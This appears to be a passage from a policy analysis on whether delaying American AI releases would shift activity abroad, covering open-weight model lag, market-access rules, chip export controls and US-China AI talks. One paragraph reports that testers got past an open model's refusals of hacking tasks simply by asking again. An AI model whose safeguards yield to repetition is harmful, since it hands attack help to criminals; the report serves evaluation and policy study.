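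Leakage may be lower than economic models predict. The UN climate panel's 2007 report (IPCC 2007) cited a leakage estimate of 29 percent for cement, but also a literature review that concluded substantial leakage was unlikely in practice. Transport costs, local market conditions, differences between products and incomplete information all favour local producers. Transport costs don't protect AI developers, though a hospital may still prefer a supplier it knows.

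Studies of emissions trading schemes in operation found leakage in some places and not in others. According to *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, leakage occurred in electricity trade between American states and in investment that moved away from the European Union's scheme and China's pilot schemes, while the evidence on trade in goods was mixed. Electricity is a better comparison for AI than cement, because buyers can switch suppliers almost immediately. But governments gave many exposed factories free permits, so the studies are weak evidence of how much leakage a strict policy would cause.

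### How close the followers are

The best measurements compare closed American models with open-weight ones, the strongest of which come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A lag of four months means that the best open model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research institute's collection of findings, and on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

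| Ability | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | To October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two institutes use different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the hacking gap widened. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, or assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview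 and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The real gap may be wider than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones, which are easier for developers to train for.

If every American developer waited three months before each release but kept building its next models during the wait, every release would arrive three months later than before. Foreign developers who had been four months behind would then be about one month behind, and the gap would shrink no further. The losses from halting training, by contrast, add up. After two three-month halts, foreign developers who kept their pace would be two months ahead, though they would probably lose some of that pace without new American models to learn from.

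The lag also limits how long a company can keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands by withholding its own model. On AISI's figures, an open model with similar hacking skills could appear four to seven months later. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to repair their systems. Defenders would need to use that time, because researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A domestic delay is therefore more useful against criminals if officials and software companies know what the withheld model can do. It can also prevent accidents during testing, like the July attack on Hugging Face, regardless of what foreign companies release.

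### Four ways for activity to move

Customers who cannot get a new American model may buy a foreign one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth. Foreign models can also be cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

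A customer can run a foreign open-weight model on its own computers without buying anything from the developer. Leakage of this kind continues even after the rule that caused it ends, because nobody can recall the copies. AISI found few obstacles to misuse in the models it tested. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

A company can train AI models on computers rented in another country. Chinese developers already do this, mostly in Southeast Asia, to get around American chip controls. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. An American developer could do the same to escape a domestic pause that applied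 to data centres but not to the companies using them. That would take more effort than reincorporating in Nevada to shed a corporate duty, but the Chinese example suggests it is practical on a large scale.

**Staff and capital.** Researchers who dislike a pause could join a foreign developer, and investors could fund one. The evidence for this is the thinnest of the four. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft within days of Sam Altman's firing, but they would have stayed in the same country. Visas, language and politics would stop many of them from moving to China. The carbon studies of investment suggest that money moves more easily, although American law already restricts some investment in Chinese AI.

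### Rules tied to market access

A government can apply its rules to any company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union has the same duties whether it is in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou, and the fines depend on its worldwide revenue. Hadfield's registration plan, which works through buyers, would have a similar effect in the United States.

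Rules that cover every model sold in a market, wherever it was trained, resemble a border carbon adjustment. They stop foreign developers, and domestic companies that train abroad, from winning local customers by taking less care. They also have much the same weakness, since they don't affect models sold only in other countries. Enforcement can be hard too. European officials, for example, would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe or to remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

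A developer can also keep its newest models out of the regulated market. Tom's Hardware reports complaints that the AI Act delays Europeans' access to cutting-edge models. Exclusion is a stronger threat when the market is large, so any developer with global ambitions would find joint American and European rules hard to ignore.

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds, according to Business Standard. A ban would reduce Chinese developers' sales to American companies, but it would also remove American developers' cheapest competitors without guaranteeing that American developers would take more care.

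### Export controls on chips

Chip controls slow foreign developers without making them obey any safety rule. Developers need advanced chips to train models and to serve many customers, and American companies design the best ones.

US policy on exporting advanced chips to China changed direction twice in 2026. In January the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), loosened it by replacing a presumption against licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions printed in the Federal Register limit a seller's shipments of a product to China to half of its shipments to American users. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according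 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A larger gap was that Chinese companies could still rent time on chips owned by others, because the licence requirement applied to shipments of chips. BIS confirmed in May that the requirement already covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

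On 19 November BIS tightened the rules. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have reason to know the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing work among several buildings. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

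The main doubt about export controls is how well they are enforced. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China. If he is right, the four-month lag already reflects a good deal of evasion, and better enforcement might widen it.

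Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. They preserve the American lead but don't determine how developers use it. Developers could use the extra time to test more carefully, but a company may use it to build the next model faster.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An American delay would be much less of a disadvantage if China's developers had to run the same tests. The two governments have taken small steps towards discussing this. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's account of the agreement, described in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also included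 a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California did not count the Hugging Face attack as reportable. Washington might therefore have nothing to send Beijing unless a company volunteered the information.

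In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent is the source for this agreement, which no written statement included, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. There appears to be no public report of the round of talks due by November.

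None of this requires a developer to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The chip rule has strained relations further. Beijing threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

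### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

Mark Zuckerberg has warned that a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead, and the danger of falling behind is real. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using. Safety tests at American companies would do nothing about those models, and a government that fell behind in hacking ability might be unable to protect its hospitals. For threats of this kind, foreign progress matters more than the leakage rate.

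The size of the claim is harder to defend. A month is a quarter of the general lag Epoch AI measured and about a sixth of the lag it measured in hacking. The argument is stronger against a long halt that binds only American developers, since two three-month halts could use up the whole lead. The argument also depends on Chinese developers keeping their pace whatever the Americans do. If they speed up because the leaders are racing, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, an American slowdown might give them less reason to hurry.

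Companies have commercial motives both for opposing restraint and for calling for it. Meta would avoid a government review if Zuckerberg's argument prevailed. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, is suspicious of American companies' calls for a slower pace. She told Tom's Hardware that these came just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the companies' prices, although she believes their worries about safety are genuine too.

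China also restrains its own developers. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. American companies face no comparable federal check. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI.

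But the Chinese rules offer little protection against the dangers that an American mandate would target. They mainly cover political content and other unlawful output, and they exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore publish a model for foreigners to download without the assessment its domestic chatbot would need. If the dialogue's planned exchange on testing before release led both governments to require such tests for exported models too, American developers could wait for their own results with much less fear of losing customers to China.
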